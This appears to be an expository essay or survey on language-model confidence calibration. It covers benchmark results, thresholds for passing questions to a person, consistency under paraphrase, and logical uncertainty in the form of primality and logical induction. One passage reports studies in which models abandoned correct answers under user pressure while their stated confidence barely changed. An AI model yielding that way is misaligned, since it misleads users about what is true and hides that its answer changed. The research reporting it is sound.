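Researchers noticed early that calibration might not carry over to new kinds of question. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. On new kinds of task, these predictions were still partly informative but less well calibrated.

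ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared types of question directly. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and kept them private, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The others ask for precise calculations, for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered all the questions three times and stated a probability for each answer.

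Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. Five models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25 per cent, which would score 0.1875.

The ECE of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 0.086. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model had an accuracy of 46.44 per cent and a calibration error of 51 per cent, according to a May 2026 table in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. That calibration error is a root mean square error, but the difference in measures can explain at most part of the gap. No bin can be off by more than 1, so the root mean square error can't exceed the square root of the ECE calculated with the same bins, which is 0.29 here. The questions, and to some extent the prompts, must explain the rest.

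The equal division into four types was the designers' choice, and it matters a good deal. A human volunteer got 88 per cent of the calculations and 92 per cent of the physical questions right, but only 56 per cent of the questions about words and 28 per cent of the unknowable ones. Half of the benchmark would give him an accuracy of 90 per cent and the other half 42. (The four figures average 66 per cent, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues report 70.5 per cent overall.)

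On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25 per cent but were right considerably more often than that. That figure follows the classical reading of probability, but it matches the frequency only if all the options are equally likely. Some kiosk colours are presumably more common than others. If so, the models' answers reflected such differences but their stated confidence did not.

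Researchers also choose how to treat refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random answer with 25 per cent confidence, so that models couldn't improve their calibration by refusing hard questions. Michael and colleagues left out unusable answers, which removed many of the law school puzzles from their results.

### A threshold that works on one benchmark only

Calibration that fails to transfer can cause practical problems if a company uses confidence to decide which answers to check. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) studied systems that give an answer if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise pass the question to a person. He tested eleven models small enough to run on a laptop, using school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options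 include common misconceptions.

For five of the larger models, he reused on TruthfulQA the thresholds chosen on the science questions so that at most 20 per cent of the answers above them would be wrong. Every model exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. In the worst case, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, about half of the answers above the threshold were wrong.

The main reason is that the models' confidence hardly varied. For every model and both sets of questions, the median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 per cent. Larger models had smaller calibration errors because their accuracy rose towards that level. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters correctly answered 92 per cent of the science questions, with an ECE of 0.02, and 79 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions, with an ECE of 0.13.

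The largest Gemma model had an ECE of 0.07 on the science questions, but a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 51 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This is barely better than chance, so the model was much like one that gives every answer the same confidence. Such a model is calibrated on any benchmark where its accuracy happens to match that confidence.

Shen then rescaled the models' confidence separately for each set of questions. The largest Gemma model's excess on TruthfulQA fell from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the excess for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stayed near 30. His explanation is that rescaling changes the confidence values but not their order. If right and wrong answers have the same confidence before rescaling, they still do afterwards, and no threshold can separate them.

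He also describes a safer procedure, which uses 200 questions with known answers from the intended task. It counts the errors above each possible threshold and accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence limit for the error rate is within the error budget. With a budget of 20 per cent, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified, and with 10 per cent none did. On TruthfulQA, the largest Qwen model could answer 44 per cent of the questions by itself, and 14 per cent of those answers were wrong. The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same distribution as the 200, so it doesn't cover a switch to another benchmark.

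The distribution of test questions includes the order of the answer options. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen first used, the right answer came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored perfectly. After he shuffled the options, the same strategy was right 24.8 per cent of the time.

### Finer classes of questions

If one benchmark is too broad a class, researchers can divide its questions and require calibration within each part. A measure called grouping loss shows how much a single calibration figure may be hiding. Let $S$ be the model's confidence, and let $Y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. Let $C$ be the accuracy among all answers with the same confidence, and let $Q$ be the probability that the answer is right given everything about the question. The expected Brier score then has three parts:

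$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2] + \mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)].$$

The three parts are the calibration error, the grouping loss and the uncertainty that would remain even with the best possible confidence. For the model that gives 70 per cent to both history and chemistry, $C$ is 0.7. If only the subject matters, $Q$ is 0.9 or 0.5, and the parts are 0, 0.04 and 0.17, in that order. They add up to the Brier score of 0.21 from the first example, and distinguishing the subjects would remove the grouping loss of 0.04.

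If each answer is already certain to be right or wrong, $Q$ is 1 or 0, and the parts are 0, 0.21 and 0. The same test results fit both descriptions, so researchers can only estimate a lower bound. They divide the questions into groups and measure how much accuracy differs between groups at the same confidence, as Alexandre Perez-Lebel and colleagues did for neural networks in 2023. Lihu Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024 and found that overconfidence depended partly on the nationality of the person a question was about.

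Gianluca Detommaso and colleagues (2024) apply multicalibration to language models. A hospital can group patients by the ages and diagnoses in its records, but a question to a chatbot is only text, so Detommaso and colleagues create groups in two ways. They convert the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, and group the embeddings into clusters. They also have the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt and use the answers as labels. They report better calibration within groups and better accuracy than earlier methods.

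QA-calibration, by Putra Manggala and colleagues (2024), puts each question and answer into exactly one group. If $\beta$ is the rule that assigns the groups, the requirement is

$$\Pr[\,Y = 1 \mid S = p,\ \beta = b\,] = p \quad \text{for every confidence } p \text{ and group } b.$$

Manggala and colleagues prove that their method approximately meets this for any distribution of questions, if the calibration data and the future questions come from the same distribution. The student's "50 per cent" would then mean that about half of the answers with that confidence in her question's group are right. This is much more useful to her than a rate for the whole benchmark, but whoever wrote $\beta$ chose her reference class, and a different rule could give her a different number. Multicalibration doesn't require choosing a single reference class, though its number accounts only for the groups somebody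 thought to include.

Finer groups also need more data. With 20 subjects and 10 levels of confidence, there are 200 combinations to check. SimpleQA's 4,326 questions would give an average of about 22 per combination, and the margin of error for an accuracy near 50% would be about 21 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 77,000 questions.

Multicalibration and QA-calibration would both make the confidence on chemistry questions more useful to the student if her question were like a random draw from a group in the calibration data. But if she asks the model only about exercises that she and her classmates couldn't solve, her questions aren't a random sample of chemistry questions, and the model may be right less often on them than on the chemistry questions in the calibration data. The designers could add a group for exercises that students find hard, but they would need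 a way to recognize such an exercise from its text.

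## One question in several wordings

If a student words a chemistry question in two ways, a model may give her two different confidences for what seems to be the same question. A model has paraphrase invariance if it gives the same confidence to every wording of a question. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a model can be calibrated on each wording and still give different confidences for the same question.

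### Two calibrated wordings that conflict

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four groups of 25. Changing a question's wording doesn't change the model's answer, so its accuracy stays the same too. But wording A draws the model's attention to a feature that separates groups 1 and 2 from groups 3 and 4, while wording B draws it to one that separates groups 1 and 3 from groups 2 and 4.

| Group | Accuracy | Confidence, wording A | Confidence, wording B | Average confidence |
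| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In wording A, the model is 80 per cent confident on groups 1 and 2, where 25 + 15 = 40 of 50 answers are right, and 40 per cent confident on groups 3 and 4, where 15 + 5 = 20 of 50 are right. In wording B, it is 80 per cent confident on groups 1 and 3 and 40 per cent confident on groups 2 and 4, and the counts are again 40 and 20 out of 50. The model is perfectly calibrated in both wordings. Yet on each of the 50 questions in groups 2 and 3, its confidence is 80 per cent in one wording and 40 per cent in the other, while its accuracy across those questions is 60 per cent.

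Averaging the two numbers removes the conflict and happens to give the right figure for groups 2 and 3, but it gives 80 per cent where the rate is 100 and 40 where it is 20. The average is therefore not calibrated. Its expected calibration error is 0.10, compared with 0 for each wording alone, although its Brier score is better, at 0.18 instead of 0.20. When both wordings give 80 per cent for different reasons, the two reasons together justify a higher figure, but an average can't exceed the higher of the two numbers.

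Running Reconcile on the two wordings as if they were two models would give the same result. It would move groups 2 and 3 to 60 per cent and then stop, because no disagreement would be left.

Someone with enough answered questions could instead treat each pair of confidences as a label, and learn that "80 and 80" means 100 per cent and "40 and 40" means 20 per cent. That lowers the Brier score to 0.16. But what a pair means can't be worked out from the two numbers alone. If both wordings had drawn attention to the same feature, the two confidences would always agree, and "80 and 80" would mean only 80 per cent.

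A user might also try both wordings of each question and keep the higher confidence. She would then see 80 per cent on 75 questions, of which the model gets 55 (73 per cent) right. The model would look overconfident to her, although it is calibrated in each wording.

Wording can also affect uncertainty without affecting accuracy in real models. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) gave seven small models sentences from medical abstracts and asked whether each one stated a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the original sentences and paraphrases of them. But entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, did differ significantly for the Pythia and Dolly models. These models were close to guessing, so the result may not carry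 over to better ones.

### Rewordings that change the answer

The four-group example keeps the answers fixed, but in practice rewording a question often changes the answer. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They gave all the versions to 34 models and took each model's most probable answer, so random sampling did not affect the results. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Each question has only one correct option, so at least one of those answers was wrong.

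Most models were less accurate on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, 28 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained on the older benchmarks and partly memorized the original wording. They haven't yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so some answers may have changed because the paraphrase changed the meaning of the question.

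A model can be consistent without being accurate. Among the larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.79), but among those with up to 15 billion parameters, they tended to be less accurate (−0.51). Lunardi and colleagues find the result for small models puzzling. One explanation may be that some of these models always chose the same option number, so paraphrasing a question couldn't change their answer. In the paper's results, four of the weakest models have identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, between 22 and 27 per cent, as one would expect if they did this.

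Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, gave each question three wordings, the original and one paraphrase each from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and presented each wording with eight orders of the options. Choi calls a model confident about a wording if it picks the right answer in all eight orders, so "confident" refers to the model's record of right answers rather than a number it gives. A small Llama model was confident about one or two of the three wordings, but not all of them, for 10,274 of 31,610 questions, or nearly a third. These questions became the RoParQ benchmark.

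To score a model, Choi calculates its accuracy on each wording of question $i$ over the option orders, takes the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the three accuracies, and reports

$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\right).$$

Higher scores mean more consistency. On general knowledge, the small Llama model scored 2.19, an average deviation of 22 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43, or 9 points. This comparison is biased against Llama because its own inconsistencies determined which questions went into the benchmark.

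Choi then trained Llama to restate each question and check that it would still choose the same option. On general knowledge, its average deviation fell from 22 points to 16, and accuracy rose slightly. On mathematics, the deviation fell from 26 points to 20, but accuracy also fell, from 74 to 69 per cent.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the largest set of rewordings in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They ask a model each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings, to classify the errors it makes without expressing any doubt. If at least one version leads to the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion and conclude that the model has the knowledge. If none does, they call it a confabulation. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agree well with those based on all 30.

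For a typical semantic illusion, Google's Gemma answered only about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly, and Meta's Llama about four. This is weak evidence that the models know the answer, because a model that guesses, with a 10 per cent chance of being right each time, has a 96 per cent chance of at least one right answer in 30 independent attempts.

These counts also give a single question its own success rate, such as 5 in 30. That rate depends on the collection of wordings used, so it doesn't avoid the reference class problem. A different paraphrasing program could have produced a different collection, and neither would be a random sample of what people type.

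### Rewordings that change the confidence

If a model answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question and "Sydney" to another, it can give the two answers different confidences, such as 80 and 15 per cent, without being inconsistent. Paraphrase invariance means that its confidence in the same answer stays the same across wordings. Some researchers therefore keep the answer fixed and change only the text around it.

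Kim and Kang measured token probabilities under different prompts and found that the prompt can change whether stated confidence or token probability looks better. The result changed in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set when they measured token probability after the full prompt instead of the bare question. In 4 of the 20, the result differed even between two prompts that didn't mention confidence. Stated confidence also depended on which of two accepted forms of a correct answer the researchers supplied.

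In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took DeepSeek Flash's and Claude Sonnet 5's answers to 99 trivia questions and reworded the request for each model's confidence in its answers. One new request asked in different words how likely the answer was to be right, and another asked for the probability that it was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 1. Confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4 to 9 of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A system that sends answers below the threshold to a person would treat those answers differently only because the request was reworded. Some of the change in Claude's confidence may be chance, because the researchers couldn't turn off its random sampling.

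Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three measures for this kind of test and apply them to ten ways of estimating confidence in 11 models:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across ten wordings of the instruction, among versions that produce the same answer.
- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation across sampled answers with the same meaning.
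- Sensitivity measures how much the confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes.

For sensitivity, they sample ten answers to a question and compare the most common answer with the rarest. Let $\Delta(G, H)$ be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer in group $G$ and one in group $H$. The sensitivity for one question is

$$\bigl|\Delta(G_{\text{common}}, G_{\text{rare}}) - \Delta(G_{\text{common}}, G_{\text{common}})\bigr|,$$

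and they average this over all questions. If a model answers "Paris" eight times with confidence 0.9 and "Rome" twice with confidence 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.4. None of the three measures requires knowing which answer is right. These are some of the results for science questions, averaged over the models.

| Source of the confidence | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
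| Number stated by the model | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state after the question | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state after the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

The high figures for robustness and stability are less impressive than they look, because a method that always gives 0.7 would score 1 on both and 0 on the third measure. Stated confidence is close to such a method, since it seems to reflect how hard the question looks and hardly depends on which answer the model gave. Xia and colleagues show in a simulation that an estimate based only on the question's difficulty can have almost no calibration error and still rank right answers above wrong ones 83 per cent of the time.

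Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate, because a model that considers two answers equally likely should give them the same confidence. The robustness figures cover only changes to the wording of instructions such as "answer the question". Xia and colleagues kept the question itself unchanged to avoid altering its meaning.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a Qwen model on 1,500 facts, each worded in two ways. Confidence measured by agreement among 16 sampled answers differed between the wordings by 0.163 on average. Confidence stated by the model or read from its token probabilities differed by only 0.025. But these stated and token-based scores were nearly always close to certainty, and their calibration errors were at least 0.70 on a separate set of factual questions, so their consistency across wordings is of little use.

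The figure of 0.163 is hard to interpret, because two batches of 16 samples from the same wording will differ by about 0.13 on average if the most common answer has a probability of 0.7. Matta and colleagues argue that chance is not the explanation, because the differences grew when they took more samples in a smaller test. Sampling the same wording twice would have tested this directly. Their test also compares only the highest confidence in each wording, so a model that gave 90 per cent to "Canberra" in one wording and 90 per cent to "Sydney" in the other would show no difference.

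The smaller test covered nine models and 35 facts, with about six wordings of each fact. The gap between the highest and lowest agreement for a fact averaged between 0.25 and 0.68, depending on the model. Among the Llama models, the gap grew with size, from 0.25 for the smallest to 0.63 for the largest. The paper says in one place that smaller models are more sensitive to wording and in another that invariance worsens with size. These figures support the second statement.

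### When two strings ask the same question

These tests assume that the wordings all express the same question, and the researchers mostly let a language model write suitable paraphrases. It isn't obvious what makes a paraphrase suitable.

Logical equivalence is a natural criterion for deciding when two wordings ask the same question, but it is too broad. "Is the answer right?" and "Is the answer wrong?" are different questions, but the answer to one settles the other, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. "Is 1,001 divisible by 13?" and "Is 13 times 77 equal to 1,001?" also have the same answer in every possible circumstance. However, the second version supplies the result of the division, and most people would be quicker to trust their answer to it. Treating these as one question ignores the division that the first version leaves to the reader.

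People can also use the same words to ask different questions. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) gives the example "Where is the bank?", where "bank" could mean a financial institution or the edge of a river. Suppose 80 per cent of the people who ask this mean the financial institution, and a model's answer is 90 per cent likely to be right for them and certainly wrong for the others. Its confidence should be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the user instead writes "Where is the nearest bank with a cash machine?", the confidence should rise to 0.9, because the new wording rules out the edge of a river.

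Other questions contain a false presupposition. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues use this example to explain the name "semantic illusion". Replacing "Moses" with "Noah" makes "two" the expected answer, but it corrects the question rather than paraphrasing it. A model's confidence in "two" should depend on whether the person marking the answer will accept it or wants the model to point out the mistake.

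Adding answer options changes a question even if its wording stays the same. Nikas and colleagues use an item that asks when the current Dalai Lama was born and offers 1935, 2000, 1965 and 1975. Someone who knows only that he is a very old man can choose 1935 with confidence, but couldn't have named the year without the list. Changing the order of the options, as Choi did, gives no such help, so the confidence should stay the same. (The word "current" causes a further difficulty, since the same string will ask about a different person once there is a new Dalai Lama.)

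A translator has to preserve a question's meaning, because a word-for-word translation can change the answer. In English, the answer to "How many zeros are there in a billion?" is nine. The German word *Billion* means a million million, so the answer to the word-for-word translation is twelve. The correct translation uses *Milliarde*. Even when the translation is correct, a model may answer the same question more accurately in one language because it learned the fact mainly from texts in that language.

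Finally, a wording can contain a hint. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) applied five kinds of user pressure to models that handle both images and text, using items the models had first answered correctly. The models gave in on 28 to 60 per cent of the items, depending on the kind of pressure. A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model may have good reason to reconsider, but its confidence should then usually change too. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), users repeated an assertion to the models. In one version of the test, GPT-5.6 Luna had an adjusted capitulation rate of 61 points, while its average stated confidence rose by only 0.033. A reader who saw only the new answer and its confidence could not tell that the model had changed its answer.

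### Meanings and strings

Matta and colleagues argue that confidence should attach to meanings. They take a class $[x]$ of all prompts that ask the same thing as $x$, and a class $[y]$ of all answers that mean the same as $y$, and define an ideal confidence as

$$c([x],[y]) = P\bigl(A_{[x]} = [y]\bigr),$$

where $A_{[x]}$ is the correct answer to the question. The probability $P$ is a credence about the world, and the world doesn't depend on how anyone phrases a question. Because the function takes a whole class of wordings as its input, it can't give two of them different values. Matta and colleagues present this as a standard for models and don't assume that any model meets it.

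The betting argument against inconsistent credences also supports this standard. If the model in the four-group example used its confidence as a ticket price, it would sell a ticket on a group 2 question for 40 cents in wording B and buy it back for 80 cents in wording A. It would lose 40 cents whether its answer was right or wrong, even though it is calibrated in both wordings.

Some evidence suggests that models contain a signal that depends more on meaning than on wording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured models' internal states for right and wrong answers, with openings such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" added to each. The internal states varied about 17 times as much between right and wrong answers as between versions of one answer. On questions it hadn't seen, a classifier trained on the original answers also ranked reworded right answers above reworded wrong ones 93 per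 cent of the time. But adding a stock opening is a very mild change, and the questions kept their wording.

The main reply to Matta and colleagues is that people choose their words for reasons, so a wording can be evidence. Compare "Where do Panama hats come from?" with "Where do Panama hats actually come from?" The word "actually" suggests that the obvious answer is wrong (the hats come from Ecuador). For a wording $w$ and an answer $y$, the odds that $y$ is right should change as follows:

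$$\text{odds after } w = \frac{P(w \mid y \text{ is right})}{P(w \mid y \text{ is wrong})} \times \text{odds before}.$$

Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.8 in the obvious answer, "Panama", which is odds of 4 to 1. If people are three times as likely to add "actually" to the question when that answer is wrong, the odds fall to 4 to 3, and the confidence to 0.57. Giving the same confidence with and without "actually" would ignore this evidence.

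The wording of a question can also be evidence about who is asking. "Can I take ibuprofen with bad kidneys?" probably comes from a patient, and "Is ibuprofen contraindicated in renal impairment?" from a nurse or a medical student. Answering "usually not" to the first and "usually yes" to the second gives the same advice. That may be enough for the patient, but an examiner might mark the student's answer wrong for leaving out the exceptions. The model's confidence in the two answers can reasonably differ because the standard for a correct answer differs.

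This reply seems right, but it doesn't excuse every inconsistency. In the four-group example, the model is equally accurate in both wordings of every question, so the wording gives no evidence about whether its answer is right. And when a researcher has a program paraphrase a question, the new words carry no information about what a user had in mind. They could still give away the answer if the program had it, and Choi gave the correct answers to the programs that paraphrased his questions. Kim and colleagues checked for this in their own paraphrases by measuring how much each rewording raised the probability of the right answer. The effect was centred near zero, both for the errors that some rewording corrected and for those that none did.

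Matta and colleagues' requirement could therefore be weaker. A model should give two wordings the same confidence if which one people choose doesn't depend on the right answer, and both call for the same standard of correctness. This is harder to test because, besides comparing the two strings, one has to know who uses which wording and why, which is a fact about the question distribution.

The test is simpler when one person puts both wordings to the model in the same conversation. The model then has nearly the same evidence whichever wording comes last, so its final confidence in a given answer should be nearly the same too. That confidence may also be better than the confidence from either wording alone. In the four-group example, the two wordings together draw attention to both features, and a model that used both features could give 100, 60, 60 and 20 per cent.

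## Confidence about a settled mathematical answer

Whether 1,000,009 is prime follows from arithmetic alone, so the answer could not have been different, and the question contains everything needed to work it out. Someone who hasn't done the calculation can still be unsure, and might base a probability on how common primes are.

### Narrowing the class of numbers

Near a large number $n$, the share of primes is about $1/\ln n$. For 1,000,009 this is 1/13.8, or 7.2 per cent, so 10,000 numbers of about that size include roughly 724 primes.

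A few quick checks narrow the class. The number 1,000,009 is odd, and leaving out the even numbers removes half of the 10,000 but none of the primes, so the share of primes doubles. Its digits add up to 10, so 3 doesn't divide it. A third of the odd numbers are multiples of 3, and leaving them out multiplies the share by 3/2. The number doesn't end in 0 or 5, and dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, so multiples of 5 and 7 can be left out too, which multiplies the share by 5/4 and then by 7/6.

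| Numbers near 1,000,009 | How many of 10,000 | Share that are prime (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10,000 | 7.2 |
| Not divisible by 2 | 5,000 | 14.5 |
| Not divisible by 2 or 3 | 3,333 | 21.7 |
| Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 2,667 | 27.1 |
| Not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 2,286 | 31.7 |
| No prime factor below 293 | about 990 | about 73 |
| Divisible by 293 | 34 | 0 |

Someone who carries on through the primes in order will find that none of the first 61, from 2 to 283, divides 1,000,009. The next prime is 293, and 293 × 3,413 = 1,000,009. (Multiplying the shares gets less accurate for larger primes. Continued up to 997, it gives 89 per cent, although every number of this size that passes all those checks is prime.)

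Until the last row, each class lies inside the one before, so the classes don't conflict the way Alfred's scouts and Canadians do, and Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics is easy to follow. Every check is correct and relevant, yet each one before the last moves the probability further from the truth. Someone who stopped at 7 would correctly guess "not prime", but if they went on to 283 they would wrongly guess "prime".

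The checks do help on average. If a person uses the share in each class as her probability and gives 0 to any number with a known factor, her average Brier score over all 10,000 numbers falls from 0.067 with no checks to 0.049 after four checks and 0.019 after 61. But her penalty on 1,000,009 rises from 0.005 to 0.10 and then to 0.53.

One can argue about whether the cancer patient has a risk of her own that narrower classes approach, but 1,000,009 has no intermediate probability of being prime. A share of 31.7 per cent describes a mixture of primes and non-primes, and 1,000,009 was always one of the non-primes. The last row gives the right figure because divisibility by 293 proves the answer, not because the class is narrow. Numbers that have no prime factor below 293 and also end in 9 form a narrower class than the one in the row above, but about 73 per cent of them are prime too.

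Other proofs that the number is composite don't require finding a factor. The number equals 1,000² + 3², and also 972² + 235². Leonhard Euler proved that a prime can be the sum of two squares in at most one way, so anyone who notices both sums can lower their probability that the number is prime from 7.2 per cent to 0.

### Why the axioms rule out 30 per cent

The standard axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, and if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent person must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. She must also give the false claim "1,000,009 is prime"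 a probability of 0, so every figure above 0 in the table is incoherent as a probability that this number is prime.

Under the axioms, a coherent person also can't learn anything by checking a calculation. She already gives "1,000,009 is odd" a probability of 1, and conditioning on something that already has probability 1 changes no probabilities.

The betting argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.317 that the number is prime pays 31.7 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A bookmaker who has divided the number by 293 and found that it isn't prime can sell her the ticket with no risk. When a person's credences about Alfred didn't add up to 1, the bookmaker could profit without knowing whether Alfred had paid, but here the bookmaker needs to know the answer. The customer's only mistake is not knowing it. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher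 Ellery Eells, who considered such a standard implausibly strong because only someone who knew every theorem could be safe from all such bets.

Telling people to treat the axioms as an ideal and get as close as they can is poor advice for someone with time for only four checks. If she gives 31.7 per cent to every number that passes them, her probability is incoherent for every one of those numbers, but her average Brier score on them is 0.22. If she gives 0 to all of them, which is coherent for those that aren't prime, her score is worse, at 0.32.

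### Credences that change with thinking

The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for people with limited reasoning ability. He later called probabilities that change through thought alone "dynamic". He applied the idea to chess, where the rules already determine the result of perfect play but a player's estimate changes as she works through the moves. On this view, the table records one person's credence at successive stages of a calculation. She can hold a credence of 31.7 per cent after four checks and 0 after 62 without contradicting herself, even though she has observed nothing new about the world.

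In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking similarly suggested relaxing the rules until a person has worked out the relevant implication. Under the relaxed rules, someone who knows that a multiple of 293 can't be prime (unless it is 293) must give "1,000,009 is not prime" at least as high a probability as "293 divides 1,000,009". But she needn't give either claim a probability of 1 until she does the division.

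Relaxing the rule permits 31.7 per cent, but it permits 5 and 95 per cent just as readily. As Garrabrant and colleagues object, it doesn't determine what probability to assign before the proof. Under Good's and Hacking's proposals, the person is not irrational to assign 31.7 per cent, but she still needs a reason to prefer that figure, such as the frequency of primes among similar numbers. To use that frequency, she has to choose which numbers count as similar.

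### A market in mathematical claims

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues look for a standard for a reasoner's beliefs that is weaker than knowing every theorem but stricter than allowing any belief. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. If the reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.3, anyone can buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Prices change daily while a separate program slowly proves theorems and adds them to a list.

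A trader is a rule for what to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. The rule has to be efficient, which means that the time needed to compute it on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Let $T_i$ be the trades on day $i$ and $D_n$ the theorems proved by day $n$. A world $W$ assigns true or false to every claim in a way that fits $D_n$, and $W(T_1 + \dots + T_n)$ is what the trader's tickets and cash would be worth in that world. The trader exploits the market if the set

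$$\{\,W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ fits } D_n\,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader can lose only a limited amount but can win without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the price of "1,000,009 is prime" stayed at 31.7 cents forever, and a trader sold one ticket a day. The trader would risk 68.3 cents on each ticket until the program proved that 293 is a factor, then gain a certain 31.7 cents on every further sale. This market isn't a logical inductor, because the trader's possible loss is limited while the possible gain is unlimited. A logical inductor's price has to fall to 0 eventually, but it may be 31.7 cents for a while.

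Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. Their program lists all efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader, in which traders later in the list get smaller shares. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world, so its gains over all days add up to at most a dollar. If any single trader could win without limit, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

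In the limit, the prices of a logical inductor obey all the axioms of probability. The prices of theorems approach $1, those of claims that contradict them approach $0, and those of claims that nobody can prove or disprove stay strictly between. The prices also reflect many patterns long before the proofs arrive. If no efficient method can predict certain very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents while the digit is still unknown. So 10 per cent can be the right probability for a settled question, in the sense that no efficient strategy can keep making money by betting against it.

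### One question on one day

Whether a number is prime is easier to determine than a late digit of π. A trader can test the number $n$ on day $n$ by trial division, which takes at most about $\sqrt{n}$ steps and so counts as efficient. A theorem in *Logical Induction* then implies that, for all large enough $n$, the price of "$n$ is prime" on day $n$ is close to 0 or 1. But the theorem gives no bound on how large $n$ must be, so 1,000,009 may be too small.

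The standard puts no limit on the price of any one claim on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23. A logical inductor could also price the false claim "1,000,009 is prime" at 99 cents for the first billion days. Dawid's result about rain forecasts had the same weakness, since a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts without failing a test.

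No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long to wait until its price is high enough and stays there. If one could, another program could use it to decide whether any claim is provable. That program would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after the waiting time on which the price was too low for a theorem. One of the searches would succeed, showing whether the claim is provable. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this for all claims about arithmetic.

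The best possible prices may still look terribly calibrated. *Logical Induction* describes claims that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each group are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π, so the best price for every claim is 50 cents. If the first four groups turn out true, false, true and false, 91 per cent of the claims are true after the third group and 9 per cent after the fourth. The percentage never settles, so a good reasoner will look badly calibrated on most days.

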